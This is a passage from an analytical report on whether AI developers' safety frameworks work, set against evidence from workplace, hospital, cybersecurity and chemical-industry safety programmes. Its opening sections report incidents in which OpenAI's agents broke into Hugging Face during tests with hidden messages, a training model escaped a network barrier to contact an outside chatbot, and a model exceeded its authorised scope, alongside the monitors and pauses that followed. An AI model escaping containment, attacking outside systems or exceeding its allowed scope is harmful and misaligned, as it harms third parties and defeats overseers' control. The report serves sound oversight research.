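The programme also contributed to the hazard. Under the framework, OpenAI tests dangerous capabilities with a version of the model that almost never refuses on safety grounds. This is sensible, because without testing a developer would not know when a model had reached a dangerous level. But it means some of a developer's riskiest activity happens during tests, before release, and more thorough testing can increase exposure to accidents. A framework that sets safeguards mainly at release would not cover this risk.

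Several outside experts thought the models had already crossed "Critical", the framework's highest threshold for hacking ability. OpenAI had committed to halt further development at that level until it had specified suitable safeguards. Tyler Johnson of the Midas Project, quoted by Nolan (2026) in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has*, believed that a plain reading of the rule put the models above the threshold. But he acknowledged that OpenAI could dispute this, because one version of the threshold refers to flaws "of all severity levels" and the flaws used in the attack may not have been severe enough. OpenAI did not answer Fortune's questions about this.

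OpenAI stopped all training and use of the prototype on July 25. It did not publicly classify the prototype as Critical, and it later called Astra the first model to receive that classification. OpenAI did roughly what the Critical rule would have required without saying that the rule applied, so someone checking only its formal classifications would have missed the response.

OpenAI wrote the most detailed account of its own failures, and outsiders have examined only part of it. For METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), two METR employees and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, worked at OpenAI over a total of six days, studying the models' behaviour. The public account of why staff let the test continue on June 27 comes from OpenAI, which said in August that it was still reviewing its response.

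METR has called for fuller inquiries, in which investigators would try to trace misbehaviour to particular training runs and judge whether the developer's planned fixes would work, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. METR estimates that such an inquiry could take weeks or months.

### More incidents, and a second escape

*OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) reported on September 16 that OpenAI was also introducing a new internal process for reporting safety problems. Four days later, a research model in training gained limited internet access through a misconfigured network and contacted an outside chatbot. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* reports that, according to OpenAI, one of the company's monitors discovered this.

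| | Hugging Face, July | Outside chatbot, September |
|---|---|---|
| Did the published framework cover the activity? | Unclear, because the main model was an unreleased prototype in testing | Unclear, because the model was still in training, though OpenAI's new monitoring rules covered frontier training |
| Did a control act before the harm? | Alerts went off, but staff let the tests continue and later restarted them | The network barrier failed, and the monitor caught the model only once it had made contact |
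| Who detected it? | Hugging Face found the intrusion, and OpenAI later connected it to its agents | OpenAI's monitor |
| What changed afterwards? | Stronger isolation, wider monitoring and clearer rules on who can stop a run | No live internet access during frontier training, and a central system that can stop a model within 35 seconds |

The two incidents allow a rough before-and-after comparison within one company. OpenAI tightened its containment and monitoring after the July incident. In September containment failed again, but monitoring apparently worked. This is weak evidence that the new monitoring rules help, because one model contacting a chatbot may be easier to spot than many agents whose messages are hidden in a busy software service. OpenAI is also the only source for the claim that a monitor caught the September incident.

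By August, every major AI lab had reported cyber incidents, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Anthropic disclosed in July that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured evaluations, and cases at Meta and Google involved an outside contractor, Irregular. Anthropic's breaches, like the attack on Hugging Face, happened during tests, which suggests that both Anthropic and OpenAI underestimated how dangerous testing could be.

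### Decisions to pause or hold back

A programme should also stop some activities before they cause harm. OpenAI made several decisions to do this in 2026, though it is hard to say how much its programme contributed to each.

On August 7, OpenAI concluded from early evidence that its forthcoming model Astra might be Critical in cybersecurity, so it required monitoring whenever anyone used Astra with tools. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) also announced that the company had paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which models learn from rewards, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It kept its largest planned run on hold for longer. OpenAI estimated that the new monitoring added about 20% to the computing cost of running the monitored models.

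The framework's threshold seems to have mattered here, because OpenAI tested a model, compared the result with a written standard and imposed stricter controls before releasing it. But some Astra training continued under those controls, so OpenAI did not halt development completely. This may still comply with the framework, which requires a halt only until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards, but an outsider can't tell whether OpenAI had done so in time. In the 2025 framework, OpenAI also expected to update the document before any model became Critical, but Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI was still revising it eleven days after the finding about Astra.

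The August changes had two possible causes. OpenAI told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", but that the incident had made the work more urgent (Fortune, *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, 2026). Eight days later, OpenAI described the changes as a response to the attack and, separately, to Astra's capabilities. Because the attack and the finding about Astra came within a month of each other, outsiders cannot tell what the threshold would have achieved on its own.

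The September pause had a clearer trigger. After the model contacted the chatbot, OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. It resumed this work on October 1 with the models cut off from the internet, so in this case an incident led to a safeguard.

Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported in September that OpenAI had also shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. In November, OpenAI gave the model as an example of one it was holding back until it could meet its safety standards. The company acted before the public had access, and probably gave up revenue to do so. But the thresholds in the 2025 framework concern a model's capabilities, and staying within scope is a matter of behaviour. The framework deals with behaviour mainly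 through the safeguards it requires for very capable models. It's therefore unclear whether managers were following a written rule when they stopped the release or used their own judgement.

These decisions are more informative than a document because pausing hurts a developer's business. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reported on December 1 that OpenAI said its pause had hurt it competitively and that it could not know if rivals applied similar standards. In Spence's terms, a careless developer would find such a signal harder to copy than a well-written framework. The signal is weaker after a public scandal, when carrying on as normal may hurt a company more than pausing would. Anthropic delayed the first stage of training for new frontier models by six weeks and said the decision had nothing to do with any safety incident. If that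 is true, the delay is better evidence of ordinary caution, but the public has only Anthropic's word for the reason.

OpenAI has also started to write down what should have to be demonstrated about a training run before it continues. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on September 28, sets out early guidelines for technical safeguards, operating practices and investigating misbehaviour. It describes full safety cases as an aim and accepts that making them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power would be difficult. According to The Insider, any research task in which a model acts as an agent now needs an approved safety case.

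Esso's formal risk assessments also looked thorough on paper, so its experience is a reason for caution. Much depends on who reviews the safety cases and how much time they have. The Financial Times reported that at the end of July OpenAI disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, and divided the work among other teams. OpenAI denies disbanding the team, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026).

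### Limits of accident cases

Investigators mostly study firms where something went wrong, which can make programmes look useless even when they work well. Suppose 900 plants have a programme and 100 do not, and in a given year 1% of the first group and 3% of the second have a major accident. Nine of the twelve accident reports would describe a plant with a programme, even though those plants had a third of the accident rate of the others. Texas City and Longford show that a firm can put a lot of work into safety and still have a disaster, but not how many disasters such work prevented elsewhere.

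Decisions to hold back a model have the opposite bias. Companies have much more reason to publicise a release they stopped for safety than to describe one they should have stopped. Nor can anyone observe what GPT-6.1 Astra would have done if OpenAI had released it. It might have caused serious harm or only annoyed users by occasionally doing more than they asked.

Hindsight also makes the June 27 alert look decisive. Readers know what happened in July, but the staff on call did not, and they may have seen many similar alerts that were false alarms. If 500 such alerts arrive in a year and only one precedes a break-in, a responder who dismisses them all will be right 99.8% of the time. To judge the decision fairly, an investigator would need to know how often such alerts were false and what would have been lost by stopping the test.

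This excuses OpenAI only partly. Stopping an evaluation for a day does little harm compared with a break-in at another company, so it can make sense to stop even if most alerts are false. OpenAI also had several warnings in six weeks. The company seems to have been unsure how much blame to accept, since it published two accounts on August 26 that differ by one word. It wrote in the technical report that some of the early signals "could" have triggered an earlier response, and in the summary that they "should" have.

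The quality of an investigation also depends on who controls the evidence. The Longford commissioners heard weeks of testimony, and the Baker Panel visited refineries and interviewed staff. METR's investigators had only a few days at OpenAI, although they wrote that OpenAI had redacted nothing important to their conclusions beyond what they noted. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* called OpenAI's terms of access too restrictive and wanted a neutral body with the access and editorial independence of the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American air accidents.

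Access has improved since then. On November 16, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside evaluators: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo will have six people working inside OpenAI for four months and will publish two reports. The late-November blog post *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by thezvi, welcomes the agreements but argues that they fall short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised in September. Under Apollo's terms, OpenAI can ask Apollo to leave out confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. That restriction could matter when investigating why somebody ignored an alert, because the best evidence may be what that person remembers.

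Finally, several incidents may provide only one or two independent pieces of evidence. The cases at Meta and Google both involved the contractor Irregular, so a weakness there could have affected both companies however good their own programmes were. Counting the cases as two independent failures would overstate the evidence about developers' programmes, though they are good evidence that a programme needs to cover contractors.

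The same problem affects counts within one company. California sued OpenAI in November, and its attorney general, Rob Bonta, said that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. A court has yet to test that claim. Many of the incidents may also share a cause, such as the same training method or the same weak network. A standard formula gives the number of independent cases that would be equally informative, where n is the number of incidents and r is the average correlation between them:

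n / [1 + (n − 1)r].

If the correlation between incidents is only 0.1, 80 incidents are statistically equivalent to about nine independent ones (80 / 8.9). Because all 80 happened at OpenAI, even a perfect record of them could not show whether developers with less extensive risk-management programmes have more incidents.

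## Certified safety-management systems and injury records

Studies of ordinary workplaces can include the many firms that never have a disaster, whereas accident investigations leave them out. Tens of thousands of firms have adopted the same formal safety programme since 1999, and many more have not. Several countries keep injury records for both groups.

### What a certificate requires

OHSAS 18001 is a standard for managing health and safety at work that the British Standards Institution published in 1999. Its successor, ISO 45001, came out in 2018 and is very similar. According to *OHSAS 18001 Certification and Operating Performance* (Lo, Pagell and colleagues, 2014), a firm must identify its hazards, assess the risks, set up controls and measure how they perform. An independent organisation then audits the system. The number of certificates worldwide grew from 8,399 in 2003 to 56,251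 in 2009, and companies such as Apple and Cisco began asking their suppliers for certified systems.

ISO 45001 sets no maximum injury rate. Martin Cottam, who chairs the committee responsible for the standard, made this point in *ISO 45001* (2022), a podcast by LRQA, which sells certification. A firm has to run a system that meets the requirements, but its safety record doesn't have to be better than anyone else's, so firms with very different injury rates can hold the same certificate.

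Supporters expect certification to reduce injuries in four steps, set out by Uhrenholdt Madsen, Vester Thorsen and colleagues (2022) in *Differences in occupational health and safety efforts between adopters and non-adopters*. Preparing for the audit exposes weak procedures, which the firm then improves, for example by assessing risks more systematically. Better procedures lead to physical changes, such as fall protection, and injuries then decline. Most studies compare certification with injuries without measuring the changes in procedures or physical conditions.

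### The American and Danish studies

The best evidence that certification works comes from *Do safety management system standards indicate safer operations?* (Viswanathan, Johnson and Toffel, 2024), which combined certification records with the U.S. Bureau of Labor Statistics' injury survey for 1995 to 2016. The survey goes to nearly 230,000 workplaces a year, and the law requires private employers to answer it. According to Cottam, who was describing an earlier draft, ten certification bodies supplied the names and dates for just over 1,300 American certificates. BSI's *Management standards and certification proven to significantly increase performance throughout an organisation* (2022) reports that the analysis covered only about 300 certified workplaces. The number is probably lower because the survey takes a new sample each year and many workplaces did not appear both before and after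 certification.

Workplaces with fewer injuries were more likely to seek a certificate, which is a selection effect. In the draft, each additional injury or illness lowered the odds of adopting the standard within the next two years by 21%.

Viswanathan and colleagues paired certified workplaces with others that had a similar estimated chance of adopting the standard, then compared how their injuries changed. They estimated that certification reduced total cases by 20% and cases that led to a job transfer or restricted work by 24%. In the draft, they also found 19% fewer cases with time off work, but their estimate for the most severe cases was imprecise.

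The estimate could still include the effects of other changes that coincided with certification. If a new plant manager applies for a certificate and also replaces the old machines, the 20% will include the effect of the new machines.

*Effectiveness of OHSAS 18001 in reducing accidents at work* (Dyreborg, Vester Thorsen and colleagues, 2024) found the same selection effect in Denmark but no later improvement. The study linked a national list of certified workplaces to insurance records for 2010 to 2018 and compared 805 adopters with 12,297 matched non-adopters. Two years before certification, adopters already had 14% fewer severe accidents (rate ratio 0.86, 95% confidence interval 0.76 to 0.98). Three years after certification, the ratio was 0.85 (0.75 to 0.97). The rate for all reportable accidents did not fall either.

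Dyreborg and colleagues suggest that the early gap may exist because safer workplaces chose to certify, or because workplaces became safer while preparing for the audit. Invented figures for the missing years show why these explanations are hard to tell apart. Each number is the adopters' severe-accident rate divided by the non-adopters' rate.

| Time | If safer firms adopt | If preparation makes firms safer |
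|---|---|---|
| 5 years before certification | 0.86 | 1.00 |
| 3 years before | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| 2 years before | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| 3 years after | 0.85 | 0.85 |

Data that start two years before certification look the same in both cases. But in the second case the programme has prevented about one severe accident in seven, and a study that treats the certificate date as the start of treatment does not attribute that reduction to the programme. A mandate would be worth having in the second case but would achieve almost nothing in the first.

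Records from five or six years before certification, or from firms that prepared for an audit and then gave up, could distinguish between selection and preparation. Without such records, selection seems the more likely cause of most of the Danish gap, because preparation could explain it only if firms made nearly all of their improvement two full years before certification. A mixture of the two is also possible.

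The same doubt applies to the American selection effect, because the draft measured it over the two years before adoption. If some workplaces had few injuries in those years because they were already preparing for certification, part of the apparent selection effect is a treatment effect, and the full benefit of certification is larger than 20%.

### Why the two results differ

Chance explains some of the difference. The Danish ratio fell by about 1% (0.85 / 0.86 ≈ 0.99), but each figure has a wide interval. If the two estimates are treated as independent, the change could range from a fall of about 18% to a rise of about 18%. The Danish data are therefore compatible with a 10% improvement but hard to reconcile with a 20% improvement.

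Injury severity may explain part of the difference between the American and Danish results, but not all of it. The American result covers all recordable cases, while the main Danish result covers severe accidents, and a programme might prevent cuts and sprains without preventing amputations. However, the Danish researchers also found no improvement when they counted all reportable accidents.

The certificate also had different consequences in the two countries. Uhrenholdt Madsen and colleagues note that Denmark exempted certified workplaces from visits by its labour inspectors and marked them with a "smiley" on the regulator's website. In Denmark, certification therefore replaced public inspections with private audits. If inspections prevent injuries, the study measured the benefit of the safety-management system minus the benefit of the lost inspections. The exemption also gave firms a reason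 unrelated to safety to adopt the standard, which could have attracted more firms that wanted only the certificate.

American employers fill in the injury survey themselves, so the result could be distorted in either direction if certified firms start recording a larger or smaller share of their injuries. The Danish study used insurance records, which also have gaps but depend less on the employer's log. Neither study can show how much of its result reflects differences in how injuries were reported.

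### Dangerous sectors and safer firms

A Spanish study seems to contradict both results, because it found certification more common in more dangerous sectors. *OHSAS 18001 certification and work accidents* (Heras-Saizarbitoria, Boiral and colleagues, 2019) used a government survey in which managers at 5,147 firms reported their accidents over the previous two years. Across 51 sectors, the share of certified firms rose with the rate of minor accidents (a correlation of 0.63) and of serious ones (0.62). In construction, 45% of firms said they were certified, compared with 29% in public administration and education.

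This can be true even if the safer firms within each sector are the ones that adopt. Suppose there are 1,000 building firms and 1,000 office firms, all of the same size:

| | Certified firms | Injuries per certified firm | Injuries per other firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building | 400 | 9.0 | 11.0 |
| Offices | 100 | 1.8 | 2.2 |
| All firms | 500 | 7.6 | 5.7 |

Certified firms have 18% fewer injuries than uncertified firms in the same sector, but about 32% more overall, because most of them are in construction, where injuries are more common. The American researchers compared certified workplaces with similar uncertified ones, while the Spanish correlation is between whole sectors, so both patterns could exist in the same country.

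The Spanish figures fit this explanation fairly well. In construction, certified firms had 105 minor accidents per 1,000 employees and uncertified firms had 186. Across the whole sample the rates were much closer, at 54 and 62, and the link between certification and minor accidents grew stronger once the researchers allowed for sector. It then weakened somewhat when they allowed for size, since certified firms were larger and minor accidents per employee fell as firm size rose.

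Heras-Saizarbitoria and colleagues concluded that certification was "only loosely related" to safety, partly because it explained 0.1% or less of the variation in accident rates. That figure understates the link, because a small firm's accident rate over two years is mostly chance, and no trait of the firm could explain much of the variation. The overall gap, 54 to 62, is 13%, close to the Danish one.

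Certified firms in the Spanish sample had a higher average death rate than uncertified firms, at 0.59 per 1,000 employees compared with 0.05, but this result is too unreliable to show that certified firms are deadlier. The gap may reflect only a few deaths, because the study appears to average the rates of individual firms, whatever their size. One death at a firm with two employees would then count as 500 per 1,000, which alone would raise the average for the 1,898 certified firms by 0.26, about half the gap. The study also gives two incompatible death rates for one group of service firms.

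A bigger problem is that some firms counted as certified may not have been. More than a third of the firms said they had an OHSAS 18001 certificate. Even if these were all among the largest firms in the sample, scaling up to all of Spain would give about 34,000 certified firms, or 60% of the worldwide total that Lo and colleagues report for 2009. The researchers checked managers' answers against outside records where they could, but some managers may have meant an uncertified safety system. Counting uncertified firms as certified would make any real difference between the groups look smaller.

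The study can't follow firms over time. It suggests that firms in dangerous sectors adopt the standard to look legitimate, which is the symbolic adoption that Meyer and Rowan described. But a builder also has more injuries to prevent than a university does, and so has a better practical reason to buy a safety system. Either motive could explain why adoption is more common in dangerous sectors.

*A study of the effect of OHSAS 18001 on the occupational injury rate in Iran* (Ghahramani and Summala, 2017) followed only six companies, three of them certified, from 1999 to 2009. At one certified company, yearly injuries fell from an average of 15.9 per 100 employees before certification to 4.9 afterwards, but they had already been falling for three years when it was certified. Injuries barely changed at the other two certified companies, and the study could not confirm an effect overall.

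The study's main estimate is too imprecise to show that certification fails. It is compatible with certification cutting injuries by almost four-fifths or multiplying them nearly sevenfold. Ghahramani and Summala also suspected that departments had left some injuries out of the records, perhaps deliberately once the company had its certificate.

### Light duties and audit scores in Canada

A Canadian programme shows how a change in the type of injury recorded can look like an improvement in safety. Alberta gives a Certificate of Recognition to firms whose safety-management systems pass an audit. Certified firms can save up to 20% on their injury insurance if their claims cost less than expected, and large companies in construction and oil and gas require their contractors to be certified.

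McLeod, Macpherson and colleagues (2018), in *An audit-based occupational health and safety recognition program*, matched certified firms with similar uncertified ones and compared how their injury rates changed between 2001 and 2015. The rate of injuries that kept someone off work was 14% lower at certified firms. The rate of disabling injuries, which also include those where the worker stayed at work on modified duties, was only 3% lower.

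Suppose uncertified firms have 50 injuries with time off and 50 with modified duties. A 14% reduction in injuries with time off leaves 43, and a 3% reduction in the total leaves 97, so injuries with modified duties must have risen to 54. On these invented numbers, more than half of the drop in injuries with time off comes from giving injured people lighter work. That may be good for the workers and it saves on insurance, but it doesn't prevent injuries. McLeod and colleagues also suspected that return-to-work schemes explained some of the difference.

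The American result is more convincing on this point, because cases with job transfers or restrictions fell by 24% at certified workplaces. They should have risen if those workplaces had merely moved injured people to lighter work.

Alberta's results were better in the last period, 2011 to 2015, with 21% fewer injuries involving time off and 13% fewer disabling injuries. The gains were largest in manufacturing and absent in forestry. An earlier study of British Columbia's similar programme, which McLeod and colleagues summarise, found nearly the opposite, with injury rates 16% lower in forestry and little or no difference in manufacturing. If the programme worked better in certain kinds of work, neighbouring provinces should show a similar pattern. The reversal suggests that the results depend on local factors, such as the quality of auditors, or that some of the sector figures partly reflect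 chance.

Unusually, the Alberta study also tested whether a higher grade goes with a better safety record, as bodies that rate AI frameworks assume. Among certified firms, those with lower audit scores had higher injury rates. But an auditor who visits a workplace can find out more than someone who only reads its documents, so this is better evidence for audits than for scoring documents. Auditors may also have known about a firm's injuries and lowered its score because of them.

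The researchers learned nothing from the scores of firms with fewer than ten employees. Most of these firms scored close to 100%, as one would expect if the audit was too easy for them. Certification also had little or no effect on their injuries. This resembles Spence's case in which every applicant meets the requirement and employers learn nothing from it.

McLeod and colleagues concluded that the audits were good at identifying firms with lower risk, but warned against inferring that certification had caused the lower injury rates. Certified firms might already have been improving before they were certified.

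### What certified firms do differently

If certification reduces injuries, certified workplaces should be doing more about hazards than uncertified ones. Uhrenholdt Madsen and colleagues looked for this difference by surveying 630 certified and 1,917 uncertified Danish workplaces in 2017 and 2018. They asked managers and employee representatives about procedures, such as risk assessment, and about practical prevention, such as reducing physical risks. Certified workplaces scored higher on both.

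Symbolic adoption was therefore not the norm. But auditors had passed a small group of workplaces that did much less about safety than uncertified ones, and another small group that had strong procedures but little practical prevention. The true number of such workplaces could be higher, because respondents had an interest in making their workplace look good and training for an audit may teach people what to say. The survey was also taken at one time, so it can't show whether the certified workplaces did less about safety before they were certified.

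Certified workplaces report more safety activity in the survey and have fewer severe accidents in the Danish accident study, but the accidents don't become rarer after certification. Either the extra activity was there before certification, or much of it does little to prevent accidents, as Rae and Provan would suspect.

Lo and colleagues found that safety improved after certification among 211 listed American manufacturers, with larger improvements at firms whose production was more complex and tightly coupled. According to Uhrenholdt Madsen and colleagues, the study measured safety by violations of safety rules. A programme of procedures and audits ought to reduce violations, but it can do so without making an explosion less likely. The finding therefore may not count against Perrow, who doubted that management could make complex, tightly coupled systems safe.

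ISO 9001 is a standard for managing product quality, not safety. *How the ISO 9001 Standard for Quality Management Systems Affects Employees* (Levine and Toffel, 2008) studied a matched sample of nearly 1,000 Californian companies. Heras-Saizarbitoria and colleagues report that it found a slight decline in injury rates among adopters. Orderly management may therefore prevent some injuries even when safety is not its aim. Some of the benefit credited to safety standards could also come from orderly management, in which case a firm might get that benefit from any serious effort to organise its work.

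Levine and Toffel also found that adopters were much less likely to go out of business than similar firms. A study that follows only the survivors could therefore understate the benefit of certification, because it might compare ordinary adopters with unusually strong non-adopters.

### What reviews of the evidence conclude

Reviewers have been more cautious about these systems than the companies that sell certificates. In 2007 Robson and colleagues found 13 original studies of safety-management systems. The results were mostly favourable, but Uhrenholdt Madsen and colleagues note that only one study was high quality and that the review found too little evidence to recommend for or against the systems. McLeod and colleagues point out that many of the studies had no comparison group.

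*A systematic review of the effectiveness of safety management systems*, published later by the Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB), was more positive. Several studies had found significantly lower accident rates at organisations with certified systems, and the review concluded that these systems appear to reduce accidents in high-risk industries. However, it found few good evaluations, and results differed on which parts of a system mattered most. The studies therefore give little help in deciding whether an AI developer's framework should have, say, a more detailed audit clause or better risk assessments.

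*Making occupational health and safety management systems 'work'* (Uhrenholdt Madsen, Kirkegaard and colleagues, 2020) examines when OHSAS 18001 works, rather than whether it does. It concludes that the standard works in particular settings, for example where a firm fits the system into its ordinary business and learns from it. This is plausible but hard to test, because a supporter can blame any failure on the setting.

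The systematic review *Safety interventions for the prevention of accidents at work* covers a much wider range of measures. It found strong evidence that changing how a group or organisation works is more effective than trying to change individual behaviour. Engineering controls, meaning physical changes to equipment or the workplace, were more effective than other approaches, particularly when they protected people without anyone having to choose to use them, as a guard built into a machine does. On this evidence, a management system is most likely to prevent injuries if it gets the firm to install such controls. For an AI developer, the nearest equivalent might be cutting off a model's internet access during training rather than telling staff to watch for misuse of that access.

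Some favourable figures come from organisations with a stake in the answer. Italy's accreditation body, ACCREDIA (2018), which approves certifiers, cites a study by the national work-injury insurer that found clearly fewer injuries at certified companies in 2007 to 2009. BSI called the benefits "proven" in the title of its summary of the American study, and told companies not to wait for further research. The American study supports a benefit, but "proven" is too strong given the Danish result and the possibility that some other change made alongside certification may have reduced injuries.

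### Hospital accreditation

Hospital deaths are much harder to leave out of the records than workplace sprains, so hospitals provide a useful check. Most American hospitals pay a private organisation to accredit them, while others rely on state inspections. *Association between patient outcomes and accreditation in US hospitals* (Lam et al., *BMJ*, 2018) compared about 3,300 accredited hospitals with about 1,100 state-inspected ones, using records of more than four million patients aged 65 or over.

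Among patients with common medical conditions, 10.2% died within 30 days at accredited hospitals and 10.6% at other hospitals. This difference was not statistically significant under the study's threshold, which was stricter because the study tested several outcomes. Among surgical patients, the death rate was 2.4% in both groups. Accredited hospitals did have slightly fewer medical patients return within 30 days, at 22.4% compared with 23.2%.

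These differences are much smaller than those in the injury studies, and even they could be selection effects, because the study did not follow hospitals before and after accreditation. The study compared accredited hospitals with hospitals that state inspectors visited, so it did not test oversight against no oversight. If both kinds of review prevented the same number of deaths, the death rates would match even though both were effective. The finding is therefore more relevant to choosing between private and public oversight than to deciding whether hospitals need oversight.

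### Security controls and cyber incidents

Firms that defend computer systems resemble AI developers more than factories or hospitals do. The main international standard for information security is ISO/IEC 27001. Like OHSAS 18001, it certifies a firm's management system, and it sets no maximum number of breaches.

Daniel Woods and Rainer Böhme reviewed studies of security and cyber incidents in *SoK: Quantifying Cyber Risk* (2021). They found that simple comparisons can give absurd results, in which firms that spend more on security or install more software updates are compromised more often. This is usually because these firms have more to protect and attract more attacks.

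Woods and Böhme found that security helped explain which firms were compromised once studies accounted for the threat and each firm's exposure to it. It did so best when researchers measured security in several ways, since a single indicator, such as the budget, may be a poor guide to whether the defences work. A certificate is also a single indicator, so researchers who want to know whether a security programme helped would do better to combine certification with direct measurements, such as how quickly the firm fixes known flaws.

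Correcting for exposure is harder for AI developers. A factory's payroll records show the hours worked, but a developer can count only the attacks it detects, and some of the danger comes from the model itself. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face from inside a test, so a count of outside attackers would have missed that exposure. A comparison of developers' security would need to account for how many agents each one runs, what those agents can do and what systems they can reach.

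## Voluntary industry codes: the chemical industry's Responsible Care

Responsible Care, the American chemical industry's code on safety and pollution, began without the outside audits that firms must pass to have a safety system certified. Most AI developers' frameworks also began without them. Economists have compared pollution and accidents at member and non-member firms.

### A code without outside checks

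In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. King and Lenox report in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* that the share of the public with a favourable view of the chemical industry fell from 30% to 14% between 1980 and 1990. Polls also showed that most people did not distinguish between chemical companies.

The industry's main trade association, now called the American Chemistry Council, responded in the late 1980s with Responsible Care, which every member had to adopt. The programme had ten guiding principles and six codes, with over 100 management practices in areas such as process safety, pollution prevention and emergency response.

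The codes prescribed activities but not results. One of them required companies to keep reducing waste but set no amount, and King and Lenox noted that a company could comply by using less office paper. Companies assessed their own progress each year, and the chief executive signed the assessment. One of the association's board members called its approach to enforcement a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a company that persistently ignored the codes, but it had not expelled any when King and Lenox wrote in 2000.

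In 1992 a campaign group phoned 192 participating plants with nine questions about policies they had promised to make public. Only 58% responded, and about 19 plants (17% of those that responded) answered every question. The industry association introduced reviews by industry peers in 1996. The group repeated its test two years later, and only a quarter of plants were willing and able to share the information. *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2014) describes both tests. From 2005 the association required independent certification, which members had to obtain by the end of 2007 and renew every three years.

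Chemical companies had a reason to care about their competitors' accidents. Barnett and King, in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, found that an accident at one company harmed the others more after a major crisis in the industry, and less once Responsible Care existed. This finding doesn't show whether accidents became less frequent, since a code could protect the industry's reputation in this way without preventing any.

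### How far AI frameworks resemble it

AI developers also wrote their frameworks voluntarily, amid public concern about their industry. They mostly set their own thresholds and judge for themselves whether they have met them. They may share a reputation too, since a disaster at one developer could lead to stricter laws for all.

Unlike in Responsible Care, each AI developer writes its own framework, and no association can expel it for breaking the rules. The closest equivalent to a common code is the set of commitments that companies made in Seoul in 2024. California can now fine a large developer for breaking its own framework, whereas Responsible Care relied on the association for enforcement. The AI frameworks also concentrate on rare and severe harms, while the chemical codes covered ordinary workplace safety as well as explosions.

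Researchers have far better data on the chemical industry. Plants had to report toxic emissions and serious accidents to the federal government whether or not their owners had joined Responsible Care, and more than a thousand companies had not joined.

### Pollution at members' plants

King and Lenox followed 3,606 plants from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity, so that one pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They then compared each plant's emissions with the emissions expected of a plant its size in the same line of business.

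Companies that polluted more than expected were more likely to belong to Responsible Care in 1990, as were larger companies and those with well-known names. This selection effect makes members look worse. It could also give them more room to improve, but they didn't improve faster. From 1990, non-members' yearly rate of improvement was about 11 percentage points higher than in the late 1980s, while members' rate was only about 2 points higher.

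Members again improved more slowly than non-members on a measure that compared companies with others in the same sector, but the gap was no longer statistically significant once King and Lenox allowed for fixed differences between companies. With that method, the estimated effect of membership depends only on companies that joined or left, and membership grew only from 130 to 160 in those years. The study is therefore stronger evidence that the code brought no large benefit than that it did harm. King and Lenox also acknowledged that members may have reported their emissions more accurately, which would make them look dirtier.

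Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, estimated that participating in Responsible Care raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% compared with equivalent non-participating plants. They studied 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001 and used instrumental variables because companies chose whether to join. One instrument was whether a company had belonged to the industry association before Responsible Care existed. Pollution across the sample was falling by 4% a year, so the estimated increase would put members nearly four years behind.

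The estimate assumes that early membership is connected with pollution only through the code. If companies that joined the association early also had older plants, the estimate could include the effects of old equipment. The two studies also cover many of the same plants and years, so their findings aren't independent. Still, neither found any sign that the early code reduced pollution.

### Accidents at members' plants

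*Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) found that Responsible Care led to a large reduction in accidents. The study covered 2,963 plants owned by 1,867 firms between 1988 and 2001. It counted accidents that employers had to report to the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) because at least one person died or at least three went to hospital.

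Finger and Gamper-Rabindran's *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?* gives a main estimate that participation prevented 2.99 accidents per 100 plants a year, a reduction of 69.3%. Matching members' plants with similar plants outside the programme instead gave an estimate of only 0.66. The table compares the accident rates behind these figures. The observed rates and the 4.31 come from slides on the study, and the 2.25 is the members' observed rate plus 0.66.

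| | Accidents per 100 plants a year |
|---|---|
| Non-members, observed | 1.12 |
| Members, observed | 1.59 |
| Members without the code, estimated by matching | about 2.25 |
| Members without the code, estimated by instrumental variable | 4.31 |

Responsible Care members had more accidents than non-members, but both estimates imply that members' plants were more dangerous to begin with. Comparing raw accident figures therefore makes the code look useless or harmful. The matching estimate is that members would have had about twice as many accidents as non-members if they had not joined, and that the code cut their accidents by about 29%. The instrumental-variable estimate is that they would have had nearly four times as many as non-members without joining.

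That second figure is hard to believe. The study has 7,929 yearly observations of members' plants, so a rate of 4.31 implies about 342 accidents without the code, but all the plants in the study, members' and non-members' together, had only 304.

Another result suggests that the model is unreliable. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran also estimated the effect on a narrower group of accidents, those that involved a violation related to the codes or a failure in a chemical process. The model predicts that, without the code, members would have 6.70 of these accidents per 100 plants a year but only 4.31 accidents of all kinds, which is impossible because the total includes the narrower group.

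The main estimate is also imprecise. It is statistically significant at the 10% level but not at the usual 5% level. The estimated reduction in fatal accidents alone was 0.60 per 100 plants a year and was not significant.

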